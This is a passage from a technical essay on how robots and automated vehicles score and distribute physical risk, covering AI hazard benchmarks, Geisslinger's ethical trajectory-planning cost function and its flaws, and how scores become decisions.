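The classifier's output also doesn't measure how bad the action is. Stealing a pencil and poisoning someone's tea could both get 99%, because nearly everyone would call both wrong. When people condemn an action, they have already considered how likely it was to hurt someone, how badly, and whether there was an excuse, so multiplying the output by a severity would count severity twice. A designer could still use the output in an expected-harm calculation by including "people condemn what the robot did" as an outcome, but someone would have to decide how bad that outcome is compared with a broken leg.

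For the utilitarian part of ETHICS, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, and a model called RoBERTa-large learned to assign each scenario a value. "My cup is half full" got 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" got −1.7. Winning $100,000 scored higher than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth scored higher than the narrator's being in a severe car accident. A planner that used these values as severities could change its route because someone rephrased the task.

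### Asking a general model instead

Robot developers increasingly ask a large language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, whether an instruction is dangerous, instead of using a special classifier. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), tests how well this works. To build it, the researchers took pictures of ordinary homes and offices, used an image model to add hazards such as a chainsaw on a table, and generated instructions for the robot in each scene. They generated more scenarios from hospital injury reports and science fiction. People then voted on whether the instructions were undesirable, which gave 1,140 labels.

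"Undesirable" is broader than "unsafe", and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that it is subjective. They measure agreement as the share of questions on which the model's yes or no matches the human label. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time over the whole benchmark. On the injury scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo each matched the human labels about 90% of the time.

The wording of the prompt matters a lot. Sermanet and colleagues put different lists of rules, called "constitutions", before the question and asked whether the instruction violated them. Gemini's agreement was 64.8% with a one-line constitution called "No Rules" and 88.8% with one based on what a good person would do. The second constitution was among the best of 339, so some of its advantage may be luck. When they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad, agreement without a constitution fell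 from 83.6% to 33.6%. Agreement fell less with long and specific constitutions. One with 128 rules and about 300,000 characters still reached 80.9%, but a robot would have to process a text as long as a short novel before each decision.

The ASIMOV system can also output a *violation score*, calculated from the model's probabilities for answering "True" and "False". In a live demonstration, cutting a banana scored 0% and using a knife on a hand scored 92%. Sermanet and colleagues describe these probabilities as calibrated, but the 92% is the probability that the instruction breaks a written rule, so editing the rules can change it. In another demonstration, the system flagged cutting a banana because a rule in its constitution protected fragile items.

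### Separating severity from the effect of an action

A planner needs to know how bad the possible injury is and how each action would change the danger. ASIMOV-2.0, the successor benchmark, tests these separately. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wrote 319 scenarios from hospital reports, each with a possible action. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the action is to tell the grandmother. The questions cover the most likely injury, its severity, the effect of the action on the danger, and the severity of the most likely injury after the action. Five people answered each question, and Jindal and colleagues dropped scenarios where the answers differed too much.

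GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy on the type of injury and 88.7% on whether it would be severe. Questions about actions were harder, and the best models scored 74% on the effect of an action and 66% on the severity afterwards. This is a serious weakness for action selection, because a robot that recognises poisoning still has to compare telling the grandmother with reaching for the pill itself. Smaller models, which could run fast enough for a moving robot to use, were generally worse. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano scored 19% and 17% lower than GPT-5 at recognising severe injuries.

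### Two instructions in the same scene

Some hazards come from the combination of an instruction and a scene. Lighting a candle on a coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set the curtains on fire. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,512 such pairs of instructions, one safe and one unsafe for the same picture, so a model can't get both right by judging the picture alone.

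Lu and colleagues' labels come closer to expected harm than the votes in ASIMOV do. Experts rated each hazardous instruction from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 5 for likelihood, then multiplied the two ratings. On a sample that annotators rated again, agreement on the resulting label was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). An instruction counts as unsafe if the product is at least 9, and hazards below that were discarded. A hazard with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood has a product of only 5, so the benchmark leaves out the rare catastrophes that are hardest to learn about from experience.

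The 13 models in the main comparison accepted 88.1% of the safe instructions but flagged only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. They got both verdicts right in 24.1% of pairs, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, but they weren't guessing. GPT-5.2, for example, usually approved both instructions. It gave them different verdicts in only 17.8% of pairs and got both right in 15.7% of all pairs.

These results are for yes-or-no verdicts, and the underlying probabilities may contain more information. A model might give the windowsill a 40% probability of being unsafe and the coffee table 5%, and approve both because neither exceeds 50%. A threshold between the two would reject only the windowsill. Lu and colleagues show that extra training on the odds between "Safe" and "Unsafe" can also improve the probabilities. It gave two open models a better balance between catching hazards and accepting safe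 instructions.

A probability that is well calibrated on a benchmark could be far too high in a home. Half of the instructions in *GuardianBench* are unsafe. Suppose a model gives an instruction an 80% probability of being unsafe, or odds of 4 to 1, and this is correct for the benchmark. If only 1 in 1,000 household instructions is unsafe, and the instructions otherwise resemble those in the benchmark, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of about 0.4%. A robot that acted on the 80% would keep refusing harmless requests. Its developers would have to adjust the probability using an estimate of how often unsafe instructions occur in the homes where it will work.

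### Rating danger from a robot's camera

A score for a moving robot also has to work on what its sensors record. Jindal and colleagues found that models that did well on written scenarios did worse on video, where accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025), which mainly presents a learned spatial field, found that general models' rankings of filmed robot trajectories often disagreed with people's or varied widely.

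Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, had three open models sort images from a robot's viewpoint into four levels of danger. Wording mattered here too, and Qwen-VL with a more advanced prompt found far more of the high-danger cases than the other models did. They also tested whether the models could locate the person in the image. Models that chose the correct danger level were no better at locating the person, so a correct rating may depend on something other than the person in danger and could fail when a person appears in an unfamiliar setting.

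*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tests the calibration of three models on 34,912 frames from robots moving around people and obstacles. The models labelled each frame safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. To measure calibration, researchers group labels by the model's confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its labels that are correct. If a model is 90% confident in 1,000 labels and 700 are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, and the *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap.

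Of the three models, Qwen classified best and had the most reliable confidence, while InternVL was better at early warning in several settings. Early warning matters because a correct rating doesn't help if it arrives too late for the robot to brake. Even if a model's confidence were perfectly calibrated in this test, it wouldn't give a planner the probability it needs, such as that of a collision in the next two seconds. A confidence of 90% in "unsafe" would mean only that the label is correct nine times out of ten. Farooq and colleagues also used recorded journeys, so the models' ratings had no effect on how the robots moved.

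Newer models may do better. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains on benchmarks for following safety instructions and human proximity. But the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

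## How should risk be divided among the people affected?

A planner that knows every person's risk still needs a rule for comparing one division of risk with another. In the delivery example, the wide pass has the lower total risk, but it reduces the pedestrian's risk from 0.0012 to 0.0001 by exposing the cyclist to a risk of 0.0010. The cyclist might object that the pedestrian was the one looking at a phone, or that a fall from a bicycle is worse than anything the near pass could cause. Some planners account for such objections, usually by adding penalties to a weighted sum, but the action with the lowest sum is sometimes one the designers would not want.

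### Four terms in one cost

Geisslinger and colleagues compute the risk cost of a trajectory from four ethical principles, because they think that no single principle is enough. In the final form, from Geisslinger's thesis, the cost is:

$$J = \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i R_i \;+\; \frac{2\,w_E}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j| \;+\; w_M\bigl(\max_i H_i\bigr)^{\gamma} \;-\; \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i r_i R_i$$

Here *n* is the number of road users, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the risk to person *i*, *H<sub>i</sub>* is the harm that person would suffer in a collision, and the *w*s are weights.

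- The average-risk term is utilitarian, so a benefit to one person can outweigh a risk to another. Geisslinger calls it the Bayes principle.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over every possible pair.
- The worst-harm term looks only at the person who would be hurt most and ignores how likely that is. The exponent *γ* is at least 1 and shrinks the term.
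- The responsibility term takes back part of the average-risk cost for people who are responsible for the danger. The value *r<sub>i</sub>* runs from 0 for no responsibility to just under 1.

Geisslinger defends the combination with three imaginary choices, in each of which one principle goes wrong by itself:

| Option A | Option B | Only principle that picks A |
|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Average risk |
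| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe | Equality |
| Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst harm |

He expects many people to find option B more intuitive in all three cases. If all the weights are 1, the combined cost favours B in the first two cases. But in the third, option A has a combined cost of 0.65 plus 0.6<sup>*γ*</sup>, which is at most 1.25, while option B has a combined cost of 1.5. The planner therefore picks A, because the two principles that favour B do not outweigh the one that favours A.

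### Raising one person's risk to make things equal

The equality term can also lead a planner to a trajectory that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose the delivery robot passes a cyclist immediately and a pedestrian a second later. The robot has no passengers, so only these two people count. The cyclist's risk is 0.02 whatever the robot does afterwards, because the planner uses each person's highest risk along the trajectory. The robot can then leave the pedestrian plenty of room or pass close by her, and the worst possible harm is the same either way.

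| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Average | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of room | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Close pass | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |

With equal weights, the robot passes close to the pedestrian, which doubles her risk without benefiting the cyclist. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

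The weights determine whether it happens. If *a* is the higher of the two risks and *b* the lower, the first two terms of the cost are:

$$w_B\,\frac{a+b}{2}+w_E\,(a-b)=\left(\frac{w_B}{2}+w_E\right)a+\left(\frac{w_B}{2}-w_E\right)b$$

If *w<sub>E</sub>* is more than half of *w<sub>B</sub>*, the coefficient of *b* is negative, and the planner can lower its cost by putting the safer person in more danger. With equal weights, the cost is 1.5*a* − 0.5*b*. If *w<sub>E</sub>* is a quarter of *w<sub>B</sub>*, the cost is proportional to 0.75*a* + 0.25*b*. The person at higher risk then counts three times as much as the other, but making either person safer lowers the cost. This is much closer to Geisslinger's aim for the term, which was to stop the planner from keeping the average risk low by putting one person at high risk.

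The same limit holds for any number of people, because raising the lowest risk in the scene improves the planner's objective the most. With equal weights, raising the risk of anyone who is safer than more than three quarters of the others also improves it. When a car is among pedestrians and cyclists, the safest people are usually its passengers, so the term can favor plans that endanger them even when nobody outside benefits.

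Geisslinger mentions another possible measure of inequality, the gap between the highest and the lowest risk. Using it would make the problem of levelling down worse. Raising the lowest risk would close the gap by the full increase but raise the average by only 1/*n* of it. With ten road users, levelling down would lower the weighted total as soon as *w<sub>E</sub>* was more than a tenth of *w<sub>B</sub>*.

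### The worst harm, however unlikely

Suppose one trajectory has a 0.1% chance of a collision with harm 0.6, and another has a 95% chance of a collision with harm 0.5. The risks are 0.0006 and 0.475. A planner that used only the worst-harm term would choose the almost certain collision, because 0.5 is less than 0.6.

In a weighted sum, the other terms can overrule this, and with equal weights they would do so here. But everyday risks are tiny compared with the harms, as the delivery example shows:

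| Term | Near pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.00060 | 0.00055 |
| Equality | 0.00120 | 0.00090 |
| Worst harm, *γ* = 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Worst harm, *γ* = 12 | 0.00002 | 0.00024 |

The average-risk and equality terms both favour the wide pass. With *γ* = 1, the worst-harm term far outweighs them, and the robot takes the near pass because being knocked down (0.4) is less severe than falling off a bicycle (0.5). Geisslinger therefore sets *γ* empirically, so that the worst-harm term is on average about as large as the others. In this example, the robot takes the near pass for whole-number values of *γ* up to 11 and the wide pass from 12 onwards. An engineer who adjusts *γ* to balance the terms is therefore also deciding which of the two people the robot endangers.

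The exponent reduces the most severe harms least, since 1 raised to any power is still 1. Even with *γ* = 12, a harm of 0.99 adds 0.89 to the cost. Geisslinger's definition of the term also sets no minimum probability, so a collision with a one-in-a-million chance adds as much as the same collision with a 50% chance.

The balance also depends on how many people are in the scene. If one cyclist has a risk *R* and everybody else has none, the average-risk and equality terms add up to 3*R*/*n* with equal weights. This is 1.5*R* with two road users and 0.15*R* with twenty, while the worst-harm term stays the same. Probability therefore has less influence on the planner's choice on a crowded street than on a quiet one.

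### Less weight for people responsible for the danger

Geisslinger and colleagues give two reasons for the responsibility term. They think it is fair that people who create a danger should bear more of it. They also worry that pedestrians will step out in front of automated vehicles, knowing the vehicles will stop, and hope the term will discourage this.

Responsibility can come from three sources. The planner calculates each road user's *reachable set*, the area they could physically and legally reach by a given moment. If a cyclist could reach the site of a possible collision only by breaking a rule, the site lies outside her reachable set and the planner assigns her responsibility for the collision. It also assigns responsibility according to the options each road user has, so a driver who runs into the car in front is responsible. Finally, everyone in a motor vehicle gets a small value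 of *r* regardless of behaviour, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger in traffic. Geisslinger leaves the values of *r* for different violations to future research, and says only that running a red light should count for more than failing to signal.

He recognises that the minus sign is dangerous. If the discount exceeded a person's share of the other costs, the car would try to increase that person's risk, which would amount to punishment. His safeguard is to give the term the same weight as average risk, divide it by *n*, and keep *r* below 1. A person's risk then contributes this much to the two terms together:

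$$\frac{w_B}{n}\,(1-r_i)\,R_i$$

This can never be negative, provided the responsibility term is divided by *n*. The July 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues omits that division, so the contribution becomes *w<sub>B</sub>*(1/*n* − *r<sub>i</sub>*)*R<sub>i</sub>*. With four road users, this is negative for anyone whose *r* is above 0.25, despite the paper's assurance that the algorithm will never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. A later preprint mistakenly prints the average-risk term in place of the responsibility term, so average risk would drop out of the cost if the formula were taken literally.

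Even the corrected version doesn't fully protect people. If the responsible person is the safer of two, the coefficient of their risk is *w<sub>B</sub>*(1 − *r*)/2 − *w<sub>E</sub>*. With *r* = 0.6, this is negative once *w<sub>E</sub>* exceeds a fifth of *w<sub>B</sub>*, so the discount makes levelling down more likely for the people it applies to.

The planner may also be unable to tell whose risk it should discount. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness differs morally from one who is running for his life, and that a car can't be expected to distinguish them. Children are a harder case. Most people would not hold a six-year-old responsible for chasing a ball into the street, but the planner deliberately ignores age, so it can't exempt her.

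### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the risk to the vehicle it controls, and a standard one, which doesn't consider risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenes from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenes are recordings of real traffic, and researchers built others to be dangerous. The ethical planner used equal weights, which are well inside the range where levelling down improves an action's score.

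Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so the comparison focuses on the 100 highest values for each group. Both planners that considered risk produced lower risks than the standard planner for every group. The ethical planner exposed the ego vehicle to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed everyone else to clearly lower risks, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Vulnerable road users still faced the highest risks because they suffer more harm in a collision.

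These results are encouraging, but the risk values come from the same model whose estimates the ethical planner was minimising. The harm in the crashes that occurred in the simulation is a more independent check, and it only partly supported the results. For other road users as a group, total harm was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. That may be right, but the ethical planner was supposed to improve on the selfish one mainly by protecting other people, and the crashes don't confirm that it does.

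The other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't interact with the ego vehicle, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test. These runs can't show whether the term would deter pedestrians from stepping out, because simulated pedestrians on fixed paths can't learn. The researchers also tested the remaining terms only together, so a planner that minimised average risk alone might have protected pedestrians and cyclists just as well.

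### Kirchmair and Paulo's critique

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the critique, the planner takes some of its ethical principles out of context, and the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

Geisslinger's three imaginary choices show that the principles do conflict, which he gives in his thesis as the reason for combining them. Conflict alone is a weak objection to a weighted sum, since planners routinely weigh speed against comfort, and those conflict too. The objection is stronger if the principles can't be traded off against each other. Someone who believes that equal treatment is a right will not accept that a small enough weight can express it, and someone who values equality only because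 it protects the worst-off has no reason to want levelling down.

The complaint about context applies most clearly to the worst-harm term, which Geisslinger traces to the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's *maximin rule* is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Feldhaus, 2026) reconstructs a dispute about using this rule in cars. In 2017, the philosopher Derek Leben proposed a collision algorithm that gives priority to whoever is most at risk of death. Geoff Keeling replied that Rawls had reserved the rule for people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. A car in traffic applies principles that have already been chosen, and Rawls removed the restrictions on information by that stage. Feldhaus agrees that Leben's reading of Rawls has inaccuracies, but thinks that extending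 Rawls's ideas to cars is still worthwhile.

Keeling also argued that the rule gives too much weight to the worst-off. To save one passenger from death, Leben's algorithm would accept lifelong injuries to any number of pedestrians. Leben answered that such cases are very unlikely, and that he would always rather be one of the injured pedestrians than the dead passenger. Feldhaus points out that not everyone would, since some people who suffer severely choose to die.

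Leben's algorithm compares people's chances of survival, so a one-in-a-million chance of death has almost no effect on its result. Geisslinger's maximin term leaves out the probability of harm, so it is more vulnerable to Keeling's objection than Leben's algorithm, which Keeling was criticizing. Geisslinger reports the criticism that maximin gives the worst-off too much weight, and relies on the other terms to compensate.

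Paulo and Kirchmair argue in their later book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), that a car may swerve to save a larger group even if this harms a smaller one, but may not sacrifice someone as a means of saving others. In their example, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small automated car with one passenger into its path. They consider this impermissible. Hölzer (2025) discusses the book at length in *Enter Technico*.

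Geisslinger's cost function gives the sacrifice a lower cost than not intervening. Suppose that everyone who is hit is certain to suffer a harm of 1. The average risk of the six people is 5/6 if nobody intervenes and 1/6 if the small car blocks the way. The equality term is 1/3 in both cases, because five of the fifteen possible pairs differ by 1, and the worst harm is also the same. The sacrifice therefore has the lower cost whenever average risk has a positive weight. A car that swerves away from five pedestrians and hits one bystander produces the same numbers, but Paulo and Kirchmair would allow the swerve. The cost function takes in only risks, harms and responsibility, so it can't distinguish between the two cases. To do so, the planner would need another input, such as whether its plan only works if the person is hit.

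Hölzer objects on engineering grounds that Paulo and Kirchmair set aside the chance that a crash will kill anyone and don't explain how to weigh injuries of different severity. A planner has to handle both, and Geisslinger's cost function at least offers an answer. Hölzer thinks a car facing a crash should brake by default instead of swerving. This would remove many decisions about moving risk onto someone new, but the car would still have to choose a position in the lane during ordinary driving, when no crash is imminent.

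### Risk from the other road user's viewpoint

Geisslinger's cost uses only risks estimated from the ego vehicle's viewpoint. Tolksdorf and colleagues, whose egoistic, altruistic and collective settings appeared earlier, calculate two risks for each pair of road users, one from each viewpoint. For the first, the planner treats the ego vehicle's plan as known and the other road user's movements as uncertain. For the second, it places the other road user at the expected position and treats the ego vehicle's movements as uncertain. A driver who can't predict what the ego vehicle will do therefore has a higher risk than one who can.

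The egoistic setting uses only the first kind of risk and the altruistic setting only the second. The collective setting averages the two, which makes its cost proportional to the sum of everyone's risk. Apart from the change of viewpoint, this is Geisslinger's average-risk term without the terms for equality, worst harm or responsibility. It still cut other road users' risk cost by 8.4% to 22.3%, as mentioned earlier, so a planner can apparently treat other people much better by including their risk in its cost, even without an equality term.

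The study measures overall risk by the same collective cost that the collective planner minimises, so that planner's good result on this measure is unsurprising. The altruistic planner's poor result is more informative. At the T-junctions, it travelled less far than the egoistic planner (46 to 51 m on average, against 52 m) but was closer to the nearest vehicle (3.6 to 4.0 m, against 4.1 m), so a car that gives no weight to its own safety doesn't necessarily stay farther from other vehicles.

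The collective planner's behavior depends heavily on how uncertain other drivers are about the ego vehicle. In one merging scenario, the planner accelerated into a narrow gap between two cars when the researchers set this uncertainty to low. When they set it to moderate or high, the planner slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back. Tolksdorf and colleagues consider this desirable and compare it to self-reflection. But the planner takes the narrow gap on the assumption that other drivers can predict the car's movements, and if that assumption is wrong, the car will cut in front of someone who hasn't noticed it. The simulations don't test whether a car could estimate this uncertainty correctly, because the researchers set it themselves. They also gave all the drivers in a scenario the same uncertainty, so no scenario had one driver with the ego vehicle in the blind spot and another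 with a clear view.

The choice of scenes also limits the results. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were variations on a single hand-made T-junction, 71 were hand-made merges, and only 65 came from recorded traffic, all on one American highway. The other vehicles don't react, so a confused driver never brakes suddenly or swerves, and the confusion can't cause a crash. The cut in other road users' risk therefore means that other drivers would estimate less danger if they reasoned as the planner assumes, but it doesn't show that fewer of them would be injured.

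Tolksdorf and colleagues also claim, only partly correctly, that Geisslinger's planner accounts for none of the differences in risk between road users. The planner doesn't account for differences in uncertainty, but its harm model gives a cyclist a far higher harm value than the people in the car that hits her. The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues capture differences in harm less well because they simplify how severity changes with the viewpoint. The team expects a better severity model to produce larger differences.

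### Ranking goals instead of weighing them

A designer can rank the goals instead of weighting them. The planner first finds the trajectories that do best on the most important goal, then uses the second goal to choose among those, and so on. This is called *lexicographic optimisation*, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. *Ethical Decision-Making Platform in Autonomous Vehicles with Lexicographic Optimization Based Model Predictive Controller* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner of this kind, which Geisslinger and colleagues cite as an example of a consequentialist approach. The planner uses a model predictive controller, which plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

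If two actions are equally bad for the worst-off person, Leben's algorithm compares the next worst-off, a rule known as *leximin*. Applied to risks, this rule solves the problem of the robot that passes too close to the pedestrian. The highest risk is 0.02 on both trajectories, so the planner compares the other person's risk and chooses 0.01 over 0.02. Leximin never raises one person's risk when nobody benefits, and it needs no weights to guarantee this.

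However, a ranking allows no trade-offs. Suppose one person has a risk of 0.0200 and ten others have 0.001 each. Leximin would raise all ten to 0.019 if that brought the first person down to 0.0199. The total risk would be seven times as high, while the first person's risk would fall by far less than the error in any of the estimates. This is Keeling's objection with probabilities included.

Exact ties hardly ever occur between calculated risks, so the lower-ranked goals would usually have no influence. Designers can fix this with a tolerance, which lets through every trajectory that comes close enough to the best one on the first goal. But the choice then depends on which other trajectories happen to be available. Suppose the first goal is to minimise the highest risk to anyone, with a tolerance of 0.002, and the second is to minimise the average:

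| Trajectory | Risks to the two people | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0100 and 0.0060 | 0.0100 | 0.0080 |
| Y | 0.0115 and 0.0005 | 0.0115 | 0.0060 |
| Z | 0.0090 and 0.0080 | 0.0090 | 0.0085 |

If the planner has only X and Y, the limit is 0.0120 and both pass the first stage. The planner then chooses Y because its average is better. If it also considers Z, the limit falls to 0.0110, which rules out Y, and the planner chooses X over Z. Adding Z therefore changes the choice from Y to X, even though the robot doesn't take Z. Since planners consider only a sample of the possible trajectories, a denser sample could shift risk from one person to another even if nobody changes the ethical rules.

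A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because adding Z doesn't change the totals for X and Y. Geisslinger and colleagues use both methods. Their planner ranks trajectories by validity before it applies the weighted sum. The risk ceiling in that ranking stays the same when the planner considers another trajectory, so it avoids the problem with the tolerance. To prevent levelling down as well, they would have to keep the equality weight at or below half the average-risk weight, and lower still for people who receive a responsibility discount.

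## How does a score decide what the robot does?

A planner needs a rule that turns its scores into a choice. It can take the action with the lowest score, weigh the score against speed and comfort, or bar every action whose score exceeds a limit. Developers can also use the score in training, by capping the risk that the robot accumulates while it learns. Barring actions and capping risk both require a limit, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

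### Taking the action with the lowest score

Winfield, Blum and Liu built the "consequence engine" mentioned earlier for e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck drives towards a goal in an arena with a "hole" in it, and other e-pucks play humans who are heading for the hole. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next and scores the result for the robot and for the human. Being safe scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. Slides published by PT-AI give the scores for one situation:

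| Robot's action | Robot's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human at low speed, which is better for the human than falling into the hole.

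*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that the software on the real robots instead used a weighted sum of progress towards the goal and danger to the robot and the humans. Adding the two scores in the table gives 8 for ahead right and 10 for standing still, so a plain sum also leads to a rescue. But the two methods can lead to different actions. If a collision scored 6 instead of 4, ahead right would total 12 and the robot would stand still, while the if-then rule would still send it to the rescue.

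When one human was in danger, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Create Digital reports that it saved neither in 14 of 33 runs. According to Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, videos of the trials showed that the robot failed because it started towards one human, then detected the other and changed course, losing so much time that both fell. Winfield (2025) explains that the robot can change its decision every half second because the engine runs continuously.

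The two rescues have nearly the same score, because either one leaves the other human to fall. Sensor noise or a small movement can therefore change which rescue scores better, and the score includes no penalty for abandoning a rescue halfway. Suppose the robot needs two seconds to reach either human, and both humans will reach the hole in three. If the robot drives towards the first for one second and then turns round, it needs three more seconds to reach the second, who will reach the hole in two.

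A designer could penalise switching by letting the robot change course only if the new action is better by some margin. The robot would then no longer turn round when the two actions were nearly tied, but it would still turn if the first human stopped walking towards the hole. Ranking the two humans would also stop the robot switching back and forth, though the designer would have to justify the ranking.

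A program can end up favouring one person over another even if it doesn't rank them. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment as a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, with humans ranked above robots but not above each other. The first human never fell into the hole, but the second sometimes did. A rule for shortening the robot's route always sent it first to the corner nearest its goal. Whenever both humans were in danger, this left the hole between the robot and the second human, so the robot could save only the first.

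Choosing the lowest-risk action suits emergencies, when arriving a few seconds later hardly matters. Tolksdorf (2026) presents a system for avoiding pedestrians that selects the manoeuvre with the lowest risk, allows for uncertainty about where the pedestrian will go, and can steer as well as brake. It was tested in the real world. The rule doesn't work by itself for ordinary driving, because the lowest-risk action is often to stay parked.

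### Trading risk against speed and comfort

To get the car to move, Geisslinger and colleagues add costs for mobility and comfort to the risk cost:

$$J_{\text{total}} = w_R J_{\text{risk}} + w_M J_{\text{mobility}} + w_C J_{\text{comfort}}$$

The mobility cost favours reaching the destination quickly, and the comfort cost penalises hard acceleration and jerky motion. The weights determine how much risk the car accepts to reduce these costs. For example, if each second of delay adds 1 to the total cost and the probability of a serious injury has a weight of 100, the car accepts up to an extra 1% chance of serious injury to save one second. A weight of a million would reduce that to one in a million. An engineer who adjusts the weights until the car drives smoothly may never calculate how much risk it accepts.

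Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) gives an example from a Google patent. An automated car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving to the left lane would let the car see the light, and a green light would suggest that the truck has broken down or is making a delivery. But the move carries a small risk of a crash. The patent multiplies the magnitude of each risk by its probability. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, for a product of 2. Interfering with a planned right turn has a magnitude of 50 and is certain, for a product of 50.

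The inconvenience therefore counts 25 times as much as the risk of the crash. With these numbers, the car would accept up to a 1 in 400 chance of being hit by an oncoming vehicle to keep its right turn. The patent's numbers are only an illustration, but anyone who disagrees with them can point to the number that should change. This is harder with weights that an engineer has tuned by watching the car drive. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the vehicle's designer currently has the main say in how to balance safety, efficiency and ethics.

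### Barring actions above a limit

In a weighted sum, a large enough saving of time can justify any risk. Geisslinger and colleagues prevent this with the fixed ceiling mentioned earlier, which they call the *maximum acceptable risk*, *R*<sub>max</sub>. If *U* is the set of trajectories that the planner is considering, it may choose only from:

$$U_V=\begin{cases}\{u\in U : R(u)\le R_{\max}\} & \text{if any trajectory meets the limit}\\ U & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

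Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the car is behind a group of cyclists. Overtaking has a risk of 0.03 and staying behind has a risk of 0.001, so the planner rules out overtaking, however much time it would save.

If a car ahead brakes suddenly, every trajectory may exceed the risk limit. The planner then ignores mobility and comfort and minimises only the risk cost, including the terms for how risk is distributed, until an acceptable trajectory is available again. If hard braking has a risk of 0.03 and swerving has a risk of 0.05, it would normally brake hard. The planner can therefore exceed the "maximum", so a safety report would need to include how often this happens.

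The limit also covers only the planner's two-second horizon, so the planner doesn't check whether a series of acceptable steps leads to a position with no safe way out. A car that follows a truck closely may stay below the limit for as long as the truck is unlikely to brake. If the truck does brake, the car may have no acceptable trajectory left.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of *R*<sub>max</sub> open because they think society should decide it. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) makes a first attempt to set it by comparing automated vehicles with other means of transport and adjusting for psychological effects on acceptance. The approach comes from risk-benefit analysis, which regulators use to approve medicines. Lower limits reduced risk in 2,000 simulated scenarios, but this result doesn't establish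 which limit people should accept.

### Capping accumulated risk during training

A robot can also learn to avoid positions that lead to danger later. EthicAR, whose collision formula appeared earlier, does this through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), the car earns rewards for making progress and keeping to a desired speed, plus 25 points for arriving. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

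The software separately records a risk cost at each step, using Geisslinger's terms for average risk, equality and worst harm. Training looks for the *policy* *π*, a rule that gives an action for every situation, with the highest expected reward *J* among those that keep the expected total cost under a cap *η*:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t C_t\right]\le\eta$$

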